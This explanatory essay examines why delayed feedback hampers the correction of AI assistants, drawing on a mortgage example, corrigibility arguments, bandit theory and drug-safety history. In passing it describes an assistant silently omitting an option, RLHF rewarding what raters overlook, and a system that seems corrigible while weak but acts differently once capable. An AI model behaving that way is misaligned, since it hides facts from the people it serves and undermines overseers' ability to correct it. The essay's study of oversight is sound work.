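# Delayed harms and slow feedback in correcting AI assistants

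## Why an assistant's mistakes are expected to be correctable

An AI assistant is a computer program that answers questions and carries out tasks for someone. Today's assistants run on large language models, which learn to produce text by training on enormous collections of it. Many assistants can also compare offers, fill in forms and send applications. The person or organisation an assistant acts for is its principal. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, uses the word in much the same way.

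Principals rarely spell out everything they care about, so the assistant has to guess the rest from the request, earlier conversations and what people tend to want. This is called value inference. Askell and colleagues distinguish a principal's immediate desires (what the person is asking for right now) from the final goals behind the request, which an assistant can miss even when it does what was asked.

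Suppose a person tells an assistant to "keep my monthly costs down" and lets it choose a mortgage. The person cares most about keeping the home, but the assistant picks a loan with a low interest rate that rises steeply after 36 months. If the loan is 250,000 dollars over 30 years, at 3% for the first 36 months and 8% afterwards, the payment starts at about 1,054 dollars a month and jumps to about 1,764 in month 37. A loan at a steady 5% would have cost about 1,342 dollars every month. The assistant's choice saves nearly 290 dollars a month for three years, as the person asked, but then costs over 420 dollars a month more than the steady loan. A borrower who can neither pay that nor switch loans may lose the house.

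### Trying to help and getting it wrong

An assistant can make mistakes without being malicious or even careless. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that a system is "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what we want it to do. In an earlier essay, *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), he imagines an assistant that goes out to buy apples because it believes its principal likes them, when the principal prefers oranges. He counts that assistant as aligned because it has the right aim, even though it is wrong about what would serve that aim. He admits that the definition is imprecise, since nobody has settled what "trying" means for an AI system, and he considers "what the principal wants" even harder to define.

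The same essay distinguishes two kinds of mistakes that are easy to confuse. An assistant may not know enough about the world to foresee an action's side effect, or it may foresee the side effect but not realize that the principal would mind. If the assistant misread the contract and thought the low rate lasted 30 years, it made a factual error, which anyone with a copy of the contract could catch the same afternoon. If it read the contract correctly but wrongly judged that this person would accept a risk to the home in exchange for three years at a low rate, it made a value-inference error. No document will reveal that error, because it concerns what the principal wants, so it comes to light only if someone asks the principal or the principal reacts to what happens.

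Christiano expects an aligned assistant to ask the person when it judges the decision important enough, its guess uncertain enough and the interruption tolerable. But he notes that it can also misjudge when to ask. In the mortgage example, an assistant that underestimates how much the person fears losing the home will also underestimate how much the choice of loan matters, and so will see less reason to ask about it.

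Errors of this sort are common in current systems. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests whether models keep up when a user's preferences change. In one example, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now prefers direct answers, but never announces the change. All 25 frontier models tested sometimes answered with a preference the user had abandoned. The conversations are artificial because real ones do not reveal the underlying preference, so a researcher reading them could not tell when or why it changed. *SPIEval* (2026) tests assistants that must search a phone's scattered records, and it traces much of the trouble to the search. Models could infer preferences fairly well once they had the relevant records, but they often stopped searching before they found them and acted on something plausible. Wrong values in the details of an action accounted for 79% of failures,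 while blank details, which would at least have prompted a question, accounted for only 6%.

### Christiano's argument

People usually expect the principal to notice such mistakes and correct them. This requires the assistant to be corrigible, meaning that it lets its principal notice, stop and correct its mistakes, and helps with this. Some writers mean less by the word. The basic definition in the LessWrong wiki's entry *Corrigibility* requires only that an agent not interfere with attempts to correct it. Nayebi (2026), restating a definition by Soares and colleagues, lists five requirements, the first of which is willingness to shut down when asked. Christiano's essay *Corrigibility* (2017) uses the word most broadly, to include keeping people informed, sparing them unpleasant surprises and helping them clarify their own preferences.

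Christiano was answering a pessimistic argument that a capable agent will protect whatever goals it has, because changing them would make those goals less likely to be achieved. If its goals are a slightly distorted copy of ours, the argument goes, it will try to preserve the distortion and pass it on to any successor it helps build, so a small initial error becomes permanent.

His solution starts with an assistant that acts on what its principal wants from it in the short term, rather than on some long-range plan of its own. People have short-term preferences about the assistant itself, including that it stop when they press the off button and that it not lie to them. An assistant that serves those preferences will stop when told to, without any special machinery.

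Christiano thinks the assistant doesn't have to understand the principal very well. Predicting that someone who presses "off" wants the machine to stop takes far less insight than predicting everything they value. The mortgage assistant may have no idea how this borrower weighs the home against the monthly payment, but it can still be sure that the borrower would object to its hiding the terms of the loan. Most of the argument depends on this difference in difficulty.

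An assistant that only roughly understands its principal can still work out that the principal would like it to understand better. So it accepts corrections, looks for more of them, and tries to give any successor a more accurate understanding than its own. Assistants that start out wrong in many different ways all move towards the same place, and Christiano calls this a "broad basin of attraction". He compares the pessimists' view to walking along a balance beam, where any slip is fatal, and his own to walking along the bottom of a ravine.

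He does not extend this to an agent that accepts correction only because it serves the agent's own long-term goals. He says that even a slight divergence in values turns such an agent and its overseer into adversaries. He also calls the argument "not at all formal", and grants that a disposition learned in training can fail in the same ways as anything else learned in training. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom he credits with introducing the concept, worried that a system might look corrigible while it is less capable than people and behave quite differently once it is more capable.

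Those are serious doubts about very powerful AI, but they matter less for a program choosing a mortgage. Even someone who sets them all aside faces another difficulty.

### What the argument takes for granted about time

An assistant that wants to understand its principal better still needs a source of information. A perfectly corrigible assistant managing the mortgage would switch loans as soon as the borrower objected, but for 36 months the borrower has no reason to object, because each payment is lower than it would be on the alternative loan. If the assistant asks how it is doing, the borrower will sincerely answer "very well". Such answers are worse than no feedback, because an assistant that learns from them grows more confident that low payments were what mattered. The evidence reverses in month 37, but by then the borrower's income or the house's value may no longer meet another lender's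 requirements.

Christiano's argument therefore depends on errors becoming visible while people can still fix them. In their case for human oversight, Askell and colleagues likewise say that people should be able to find and correct a model's flaws "before they proliferate or have a negative impact on the world".

Christiano made the condition explicit in a later essay, *Low stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that we care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. Suppose an AI makes T decisions in a row, and any single decision can change the expected value of the outcome by at most ρ. Suppose also that the latency is k, meaning that developers can train the system on everything up to step t before it decides at step t + k. The aim is for the total to fall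 short of what an aligned system would achieve by at most a constant times ρk√T. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per decision shrinks towards zero as decisions accumulate. But the bound is meaningful only if ρk, the damage the system can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

Delay enters the bound through k. An assistant that made one choice a day and could learn from each after a week would have a k of 7. If it had to wait 36 months to see how a loan turned out, k would be about 1,095. To keep the same bound on the average shortfall, T must grow with the square of k, which here means roughly 24,000 times as many decisions. That is far more than the number of mortgages any household takes out. ρ is also not small when someone can lose their home because of a single decision.

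Christiano's k covers data collection and retraining, and his proof sketch assumes that trainers can work out the value of each decision exactly. He concedes that they cannot, partly because some decisions depend on facts "where we don't get any feedback until years later". He therefore lowers the target, asking only that the system do as well in expectation as an aligned one, given what is knowable at the time. That seems reasonable for uncertainty about future interest rates. It helps less with a value-inference error if the judgement collected at the time comes from a borrower who is looking at this month's payment and has not thought about month 37. A borrower who had thought about it might object at once, but the correction would then rely on foresight rather than feedback. Whether foresight can replace feedback in general is a separate question.

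Developers collect much of their feedback as immediate ratings, which people give before they know an answer's consequences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard training method, people rate or compare a model's answers in this way, and developers then adjust the model towards the preferred ones. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) criticises current methods for relying heavily on such signals, and *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) warns that they can mislead when consequences come late. These arguments concern how the method works and do not establish how often it goes wrong.

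### Wentworth's objection

Engineers try a design, see what goes wrong, fix it and try again. Correcting an assistant is one case of this process. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth (2022) thinks the process works well in most fields, and that the dangerous cases with AI are the ones where it fails. He is writing about human extinction, but one of the reasons he gives for these failures also applies directly to an assistant's everyday mistakes.

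Wentworth's example is leaded petrol. It made engines run more smoothly, but its harms were not obvious and took a long time to appear, and nobody could have found them by testing the fuel in a laboratory. A test would have had to run for decades at large scale, and Wentworth points out that this is in effect the test the world ran. (The actual history is longer and involves more than a missed test.) He concludes that trial and error is bad at fixing problems that show up only over long periods. A driver in those years could have been as willing to change fuel as Christiano's assistant is to change loans, but that willingness was no use until somebody had seen the harm.

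The damage from leaded petrol came late but was eventually discovered. Wentworth also describes problems that stay hidden however long anyone waits. In one example, a software executive rewards developers for reducing the number of error messages on a dashboard, so they stop reporting errors and the software fails silently. Wentworth thinks RLHF has the same flaw, because it rewards a model for whatever its human raters systematically overlook.

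Something similar can happen with the mortgage. Suppose the borrower would gladly have paid 20 dollars a month more to borrow from a local credit union, but the assistant dropped that offer from the shortlist without mentioning it. The borrower can discover the rising rate by checking in month 37, and can learn from the contract when to check. But no later bill will reveal the missing offer, so the borrower would learn of it only by seeing the offers that the assistant discarded.

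Readers of Wentworth's essay replied that he had made feedback sound like something a field either has or lacks. Fields differ in how quickly they get feedback, how good it is and how many attempts they allow, and people can sometimes recast a hard problem so that they can test parts of it sooner. Wentworth conceded little about advanced AI. He thinks cases in which some extra feedback would turn failure into success are too rare to matter.

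Mistakes in the everyday choices that people hand to an assistant seem correctable. A badly worded email shows its effects within hours and a poor electricity tariff with the next bill, but a poor pension plan may take 30 years to do so. One reader usefully suggested counting how many attempts fit in before the damage becomes irreversible. If feedback arrives every 36 months, for example, a decade allows three attempts.

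Wentworth and the writer Max Harms returned to the wider dispute in 2025. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, Harms asks whether very careful developers could start with a roughly corrigible AI and improve it step by step until it was fully corrigible, which is close to what Christiano had hoped for. He tentatively puts the chance at about 11%, multiplying the odds of surviving a sudden jump in the AI's abilities (75%), deception (50%) and confusion about what corrigibility is (30%). Slow feedback is not among these dangers, so the estimate applies only if the developers find out in time whether each step worked.

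Harms also asked whether many fields make progress despite problems of this kind. Wentworth answered that they mostly don't, unless something protects them, such as market pressure from customers when a fair number of them can recognise a fault. Mortgages have some of that protection. Other people's loans reached month 37 last year, and an assistant could learn from their complaints well before this borrower's payment goes up. Those complaints would be better evidence about the loan than about this borrower, though. Some of those people would have chosen the three years of low payments even if they had expected the increase, and the assistant would still have to find out whether this borrower would too.

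## The stages between a wrong choice and its repair

An assistant can't learn from other borrowers' complaints until someone has a reason to complain and someone else connects the complaint to the assistant. Feedback latency is the total time from a choice to a correction based on its results. It has four parts: the harm appears (onset), someone notices it (detection), someone works out what caused it (tracing), and whoever runs the assistant changes it (response). Repair comes afterwards and means putting things right for people who already have the wrong loan, which correcting the assistant does not do by itself.

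### What can stall each stage

In the mortgage example, the contract sets the onset latency at 36 months, but most harms have no set date. Some occur only after a trigger. For example, a family whose insurance excludes flooding learns about the exclusion only if there is a flood. Others build up slowly, such as regret and gradual over-reliance, which are examples from *Position* (2026), a paper on language models and their users' well-being. *Position* argues that immediate ratings carry little information about such harms. Collecting more immediate ratings doesn't help, because no borrower has experienced month 37 on the day they sign.

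Detection stalls when each person sees only a small piece of the harm, as happens with scattered reports of side effects from medicines. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) considers people who rely on an assistant for months. They can hardly notice a slow drift when reading their own conversations one exchange at a time, but the developer could see it in data from many users. The paper argues that a duty of care may therefore oblige developers to look for such drift.

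People can also miss a harm because they are looking for the wrong thing. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that attention to catastrophes and identifiable incidents can hide harms that accumulate through everyday use. They propose investigating this and do not assume that repeated use of AI is harmful. The mortgage fits their description because a payment that rises on the date in the contract doesn't look like an incident, and the borrower may just feel unlucky.

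Suppose a bank notices more missed payments. The assistant could be the cause, but so could unemployment, house prices or the bank's own lending rules. To check the assistant, an investigator needs a record of what it saw and did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists prompts, outside material such as web pages, the model's reasoning, and its planned and final actions as parts of that record. It suggests that companies keep these logs for longer where incidents are more likely or more serious, even before anyone has reported one, and weigh this against privacy and the cost of storage. A company that deleted its logs after a year would have none left for any loan that had reached month 37.

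Good logs still have to be analyzed, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as nascent. Value-inference errors are probably among the harder cases, because the log would show no malfunction. If the assistant never asked what the borrower wanted, the investigator may also have nothing to compare its choice with.

At the response stage the developer has to accept that there is a fault, choose a change, test it and release it. Testing is awkward because the new version's effects on borrowers will take another 36 months to appear. Decision-makers may also draw the wrong lesson from late results. *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies* (Rahmandad and Gary, 2023) bases the finding in its title on two experiments with a simulated service firm.

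Repair depends on whether the borrower can still switch loans. Updating the assistant won't return a house the borrower has already lost. The reversal window is the period in which a person can still undo a choice without too much expense or difficulty.

### How many households are committed before the fix

Suppose the assistant arranges this kind of loan for 10,000 households a month. The first households' payments jump after 36 months, people take another 12 months to detect the problem and trace it, and the developer takes 3 more to respond. Over those 51 months, the assistant arranges loans for 510,000 households. By the end, 150,000 of them have seen their payments rise, and the other 360,000 are still in their first 36 months.

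Some of these households would have accepted the later increase, so they don't have the wrong loan. If one in five would have refused it, the mistake affects 102,000 households, and 72,000 of them don't know it yet.

Faster investigation has a limited effect. Detecting and tracing the problem in 6 months instead of 12 would spare 60,000 households. Even if people did this on the day the first payment rose, and the developer responded the same day, the assistant would already have committed 360,000. Growth makes this worse because most users are then recent. If the assistant starts at 10,000 households a month and its use doubles every year, it commits roughly 3 million in 51 months, and about 92% of them have not yet reached the payment increase.

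Correcting the assistant only prevents new cases. For three years after the fix, 10,000 households a month still reach the increase. The discovery helps them somewhat, because someone can now warn them. Their notice ranges from a few days for the oldest loans to nearly 36 months for the newest. A warning is much cheaper than a rescue, but the developer or the bank has to send it and has to know who has the loans.

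Those three years can also mislead the developer. Missed payments are a lagging indicator, a measure of an outcome that is available only after the outcome has had time to occur. A developer who watched only that number would see no improvement for 36 months after a good fix, and might conclude that the fix was too weak and make a stronger change.

### Why stronger correction does not cure delay

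A simple equation describes what happens if they do:

x'(t) = −k x(t − T)

x is the remaining error, for instance how much too strongly the assistant favours low early payments. T is the delay, and k is the share of the observed error that the developer removes each month. These letters had other meanings in Christiano's bound. The left-hand side is how fast the error is changing now. The right-hand side uses the error from T months ago because the developer can't yet see anything more recent. With no delay, a larger k would remove the error sooner.

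Now let T be 36 months and k be 5% a month, and suppose the error had been 1 for a long time before correction began. For the first 36 months the developer sees the old error of 1 and so removes 0.05 a month. The true error reaches zero in month 20, but nobody can tell, and by month 36 it is −0.8. The assistant now steers people away from low early payments even when those would suit them. The developer still sees a positive error until month 56, and by then the true error is −1.3, which is worse than at the start.

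*Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (Haskovec, 2020) describes the possible outcomes, which depend only on the product kT. The outcomes for a delay of 36 months are as follows.

| Strength of correction, k | What happens to the error |
|---|---|
| Up to about 1.0% a month (kT at most 1/e) | It shrinks to zero without overshooting |
| Between 1.0% and 4.4% (kT between 1/e and π/2) | It overshoots, but the swings die out |
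| About 4.4% (kT equal to π/2) | It can swing back and forth for ever |
| Above 4.4% (kT more than π/2) | The swings keep growing |

Wang (2014), in *On the Instability and Critical Damping Conditions*, derives both limits with elementary mathematics. The lower limit comes from assuming that the error shrinks steadily, as e^(−at). Putting this into the equation gives a = k e^(aT), or aT × e^(−aT) = kT. The left-hand side is at most 1/e, when aT = 1, so the error cannot shrink steadily if kT is larger than 1/e. At the upper limit, the swings neither grow nor shrink. The function x = cos(ωt) describes such swings, and it satisfies the equation only if ωT = π/2 and ω = k, so kT = π/2. A full swing at that limit lasts four times the delay (*Delayed Dynamics with Transient Resonating Oscillations*, 2022), or 12 years for the mortgage.

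So the strongest correction that avoids overshooting is about 1% a month. If T covers all 51 months of feedback latency, this limit falls to about 0.7%. Even at the best setting, the error shrinks in the long run by only about 63% in each period of length T. A larger k makes the error shrink more slowly, so only a shorter T allows faster correction.

The equation is an illustration, not a model of AI training. Developers release new versions one at a time, and once they have traced a fault, they may be able to remove it in a single step. The equation also describes someone who treats old evidence as current. A developer who remembers that a correction is already on its way can avoid overshooting by waiting for it, but would then get only one attempt every few years.

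### What delay costs a learner that keeps records

A learning program can do better than this equation if it remembers which decision each late result belongs to. In the standard problem, the program repeatedly picks one of a few options, say three types of loan, and sees the result of each choice d decisions later. Its regret is the total it loses compared with picking the best option every time.

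Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that how much delay increases regret depends on what one can assume about the results. In the stochastic case, each type of loan has fixed odds of turning out well, and each result is an independent draw from those odds. Their method stores incoming results by type of loan and passes them to an ordinary learner whenever that learner chooses that type. It doesn't matter which household a result came from, because all results for a type of loan have the same odds. Delay adds regret only through the choices made while waiting, and this amount stays fixed however many decisions follow.

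The adversarial case assumes no pattern in the results, so one household's result may not help predict the next. For this case, Joulani and colleagues run many copies of the learner, and each copy waits for the result of its last decision before making another. A delay of d decisions requires d + 1 copies, so over n decisions each copy makes n/(d + 1). An ordinary learner's regret typically grows like √n, so the copies' combined regret is about (d + 1) × √(n/(d + 1)) = √(n(d + 1)), which is √(d + 1) times the regret without delay.

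In both cases the important quantity is the largest number of decisions still waiting for a result. If we count only the delay before onset, this is 360,000 for the mortgage assistant, the same households that have not yet felt the harm. If each bad loan counts as one unit of loss and we ignore constants, the stochastic learner needs about 36 million loans to bring the average loss down to 1%, which takes 300 years at 10,000 loans a month. The same guarantee in the adversarial case takes 3.6 billion loans and 30,000 years. These figures are not forecasts, but the hundredfold difference shows how much depends on whether future borrowers resemble past ones.

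Joulani and colleagues could not prove that these costs were unavoidable when the learner sees only the results of its own choices. Later work largely settled this. *An Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Bandits with Arbitrary Delays* (2019) gives a method for the adversarial case with regret of order √(Kn) + √(D log K), where K is the number of options, n is the number of decisions and D is the sum of all the delays. When all delays are equal, no method can do better by more than a constant factor. Delay therefore adds to the regret instead of multiplying it, but the added term keeps growing because every new decision adds to D. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2025) gives a single method that comes close to the best possible regret in both the fixed-odds and adversarial cases, without knowing in advance which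 one it faces. It starts by assuming fixed odds, occasionally retries options it has rejected, and switches strategy if the results stop fitting that assumption.

A few very slow results need not delay the rest of the learning. Thune and Cesa-Bianchi (2019), in *Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandits with Unrestricted Delays*, let the learner skip decisions whose results take too long. Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2026), in *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization*, split regret into the ordinary regret of learning and the regret that arises because the learner's choices have changed by the time a result arrives. Their method also benefits from skipping when only a few delays are extreme. Skipping works because the theory limits the loss from any one decision. It would be a bad policy for mortgages, because the slow results there are the ones that show people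 losing their homes.

Other assumptions also fit the mortgage poorly. Most of the findings above assume that the delay does not depend on how the choice turned out. Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions*, point out that in clinical trials some side effects take longer to surface than others. If bad results arrive later than good ones, the results received so far look better than the truth, and a worse option can appear to be the best. The learner can rely on the faster half of the results when delay and outcome are unrelated, but when they are related it has to wait for a fraction of about 1 − Δ/4 of the results, where Δ is the gap between the two best options on a scale from 0 to 1. With a gap of 0.2, that is 95%.

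Real assistants also apply what they learn about one loan to similar loans. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour, 2026) studies learners that do this by describing each option with m features. Delay still adds only a fixed loss if it is unrelated to the outcome. If the two are related, the loss from delay is √m times as large, or ten times as large with 100 features, and no method avoids this increase.

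The problem of tracing results to the choices that caused them also appears in this theory. *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) considers a learner that sees only the sum of the results as they arrive, as a bank might see its total of missed payments without knowing which loans the assistant chose. In the stochastic case, delay still adds only a fixed amount to the learner's losses, provided the learner knows the expected delay or a limit on it. Anyone can get this information from the mortgage contract, but there is no such source for a harm that nobody has thought of.

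Conditions can also change before the results come in. *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations* (Vernade, György and Mann, 2020) shows that if conditions change abruptly every d decisions, each result is out of date when it arrives and learning is impossible. Interest rates and lending rules can easily change within 36 months, and so can the assistant. The paper makes learning possible again by adding a signal that arrives at once and keeps a stable relation to the final outcome. In its example, a website's operator sees immediately who downloads a book and learns only later who reads it.

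### How often an incomplete goal needs updating

The learners above choose from a fixed set of options. An assistant pursuing a goal can keep moving in the same direction, so how far it gets between corrections also matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a principal who cares about L attributes of the world but gives a robot a goal that includes only J of them (J < L). The paper assumes that more of any attribute is better, that limited resources force trade-offs, and that the robot raises its score on the given goal as far as possible.

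If the robot's work reaches a steady state, every attribute the goal leaves out ends at its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, under two conditions, the principal's overall utility must eventually fall below any chosen level. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns are one reason the first condition might hold.

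The paper's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. Because attention is limited, the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The designers tell the system only about revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

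Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. (These starting values are not from the paper.) If the system shifts resources evenly, the total rises to 20, when all four stand at 5. The goal is incomplete from the start, but it does no harm up to this point because the site most lacked revenue and engagement. The total then falls. It returns to 16 when revenue and engagement reach 7 and the others drop to 1, and ends near 14 when diversity and well-being reach zero. Designers keep the whole gain if they step in at 20, but once the total falls below 16, they would have done better never to start the system. Revenue and engagement rise throughout, so neither measure shows designers that the total has started to fall.

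Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the principal replace the goal, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals of length δ. This doesn't help in the worst case, where the robot destroys a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain. The damage is immediate, so the principal's best move is to switch the robot off immediately. So they assume the robot is efficient, meaning it reduces an omitted attribute only when doing so increases one the goal includes. At each update, the principal sets the goal to the J attributes in which a small improvement would currently matter most. Within some distance of the current state, any gain on that goal also makes the principal better off. A robot with a maximum speed of ε travels at most εδ between updates. Improvement is guaranteed as long as εδ stays within that distance, which means a robot that moves twice as fast needs updates twice as often.

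The result doesn't show how large the gain is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can guarantee that the process approaches the best possible state only if the robot also leaves the omitted attributes unchanged between updates, and they concede that such a robot is hard to build. The other way to keep εδ small is to limit how hard an AI system optimises, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites their paper among works on this approach.

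They also assume that the principal sees the full state of the world at every update, which is not true in the mortgage example. The borrower's home is less secure from the day of signing, but someone who reviewed the assistant's goal every month would find nothing to change until month 37. To be safe, the assistant would have to work slowly enough to do little damage over the whole feedback latency, not just between reviews. If it arranged 100 loans a month instead of 10,000, it would commit 5,100 households in 51 months. But with so few loans, people might take longer than 12 months to notice the pattern.

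## Medicines: how late side effects are found

Drug regulators face the same trade-off with every new medicine. If only a few people take it, it can harm only a few, but doctors may miss a rare or late side effect. Companies therefore test a drug on a limited number of people before it goes on sale, and regulators keep looking for harm afterwards. This monitoring, called pharmacovigilance, is probably the best-organised search for delayed harm in any field, but it still often takes years to find a side effect.

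### What trials miss

The US Food and Drug Administration's guideline *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995), agreed with Europe and Japan, sets out how many people should try a drug before approval if patients will take it long-term for a condition that isn't life-threatening. A company normally tests the drug on about 1,500 people, including 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for a year. The reasoning is that most side effects first appear within a few months. Regulators don't expect these trials to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients.

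A short calculation shows why. Suppose a drug harms each patient with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n patients in a trial escape is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, such a clean result would take a lot of luck. Statisticians usually draw the line at a 5% chance, so the largest p that still fits a clean result is the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. If none of n patients suffers a harm, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its frequency is about 3/n. With 1,500 patients, that limit is 1 in 500. If a million people then take the drug, a trial with no cases is consistent with up to 2,000 of them being harmed. With the 100 patients treated for a year, the limit is 3%, the same figure as in the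 guideline.

The rule covers only the period of the trial. Adding patients would lower the limit for the first year but would provide no information about the fifth year. If a company tried out the mortgage assistant on 1,500 borrowers for a year, it would find no payment increases and could correctly conclude that fewer than 1 in 500 borrowers face an increase in their first year. Yet payments would rise for all 1,500 in month 37. When a study finds no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm.

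Even when the harm occurs during a trial, researchers may not recognise it. Some people have heart attacks without taking any drug, so a few heart attacks among 1,500 patients are weak evidence against a drug. The guideline calls for larger trials if a drug might make an already common illness more common, and for larger or longer ones if animal studies or related drugs suggest late effects. Both provisions depend on someone suspecting the harm in advance.

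### How long discovery takes

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 71 (32%) had at least one safety event by February 2017, meaning a withdrawal, a new boxed warning on the label or a public safety notice. For those drugs, the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years. Only 3 of the 123 events were withdrawals, so the usual response was to warn people and leave the drug on sale.

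Safety events were about twice as frequent for drugs with accelerated approval, which often rests on a proxy (a measure available soon after treatment that is supposed to predict the later outcome). *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs approved this way between 2011 and 2020. The FDA took safety action on 69% of them, after a median of 2.2 years. That figure can't be compared with the percentage from Downing and colleagues, because it includes ordinary additions to the label's warnings, which they left out.

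*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers only drugs that companies or regulators withdrew, nearly all between 1953 and 2013. It reports the time taken to notice a problem separately from the time taken to act on it.

| Median interval | All 462 products | Launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report of the harm | 8 years | 4 years |
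| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

The last row is not the sum of the other two because medians need not add up. The time from launch to first report covers onset and detection, and the time from report to withdrawal covers tracing and response. Drugs launched later tended to have their first report sooner after launch, which Onakpoya and colleagues attribute largely to better monitoring. But among drugs launched after 1960, the time from report to withdrawal did not become consistently shorter, and drugs with an early first report were not withdrawn any sooner after that report.

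Some of the apparent improvement is an artefact of the method. A drug launched in 2005 could be on a list that ends in 2013 only if its harm came to light within eight years, so harms from the same period that took longer to emerge are missing.

The evidence for withdrawing a drug was often weak. In 71% of withdrawals, the best evidence available beforehand was case reports, which describe individual patients, though this share fell to 35% for drugs launched since 2000. Countries also differed in which drugs they withdrew. Of the 462 products, 179 were withdrawn in only one country and 43 worldwide. Onakpoya and colleagues think these differences arose partly because it is hard to establish that a drug caused a harm.

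### Diethylstilbestrol: a harm in the next generation

Between 1940 and 1971, American doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Exposure and Cancer*, studies in the 1950s showed that it did not work, but doctors only prescribed it less and did not stop. In 1971 researchers linked it to clear cell adenocarcinoma, a cancer of the vagina and cervix, in young women whose mothers had taken it. The FDA soon told doctors not to give it to pregnant women, although some European doctors continued until 1978. Between 5 and 10 million Americans, counting mothers and children, were exposed.

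*Cancer of the vagina* (2021) reports that most of the cancers appeared when the daughters were between 14 and 22. A trial of the mothers alone would have missed them, however long it ran. Even a trial that included the daughters might have missed them, because only about 1 in 1,000 daughters developed the cancer. If 1,500 women had taken DES in a trial and had 750 daughters, researchers who followed every daughter into adulthood would still have had a 47% chance of seeing no cases.

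Doctors noticed the link between DES and vaginal cancer because the cases were so unusual. Vaginal cancer is rare and mostly affects women over 50, according to *A complete durable response of vaginal clear cell carcinoma with pembrolizumab*, so a cluster of patients aged 15 to 22 stood out. DES also caused infertility, which was far more common but much harder to trace to the drug. The National Cancer Institute puts the risk of infertility by age 45 at 33% for exposed daughters and 15% for other women. That is about 180 extra cases of infertility per 1,000 exposed daughters, compared with one case of the cancer. But infertility has many causes, so a doctor who saw another infertile patient would have had little reason to ask what drugs her mother had taken while pregnant.

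Tracing who was exposed to DES has become harder since. Many of the medical records no longer exist, and DES was sold under dozens of brand names, so most people who wonder whether they were exposed cannot find out. In *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women*, White, Weir and colleagues (2022) studied whether the cancer risk lasts into later life. They had no record of who had been exposed, so they compared all women born between 1947 and 1971 with women born earlier. At ages 40 to 44 they counted 135 cases, compared with about 39 expected from the earlier generation's rate. The confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.93 to 28.5, so the data are consistent with anything from no added risk to 28 times the earlier rate. Most women born in those years were never exposed to DES, and White and colleagues warn that including them could hide a real effect.

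Stopping the prescriptions protected children not yet conceived but did not help the millions already exposed. Doctors could only advise them to have regular examinations, and researchers are still studying the grandchildren of the women who took the drug.

### Rofecoxib: a harm that looked like ordinary illness

Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, went on sale in May 1999. Merck withdrew it in September 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attack and stroke. More than 80 million people had taken it by then.

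The first strong evidence came within about a year. In a trial called VIGOR, whose results reached the FDA in June 2000, 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. The trial had no placebo group, so the result could mean either that rofecoxib caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. Many people accepted the second explanation. According to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*, the FDA examined reports of heart problems in 2001 but asked Merck only to add precautions to the label. The warnings appeared in April 2002. Rofecoxib stayed on sale until a trial with a placebo group showed the same harm.

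*Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004) added up the trials in the order in which they appeared, to see whether the evidence had been good enough earlier. According to KFF Health News' *Problems With Vioxx Were Known Four Years Before Drug Was Withdrawn*, the analysis found that any protective effect of naproxen was probably too small to explain the difference, and concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier. A later analysis pooled only the trials with a placebo group. HealthDay reported that, with data up to December 2000, the rate of death or cardiovascular events on rofecoxib was 2.18 times the rate on placebo. The estimate fell to 1.35 times with data up to June 2001 and was 1.43 times by September 2004. Withdrawing the drug on the early estimate would therefore have been right, even though that estimate was too high.

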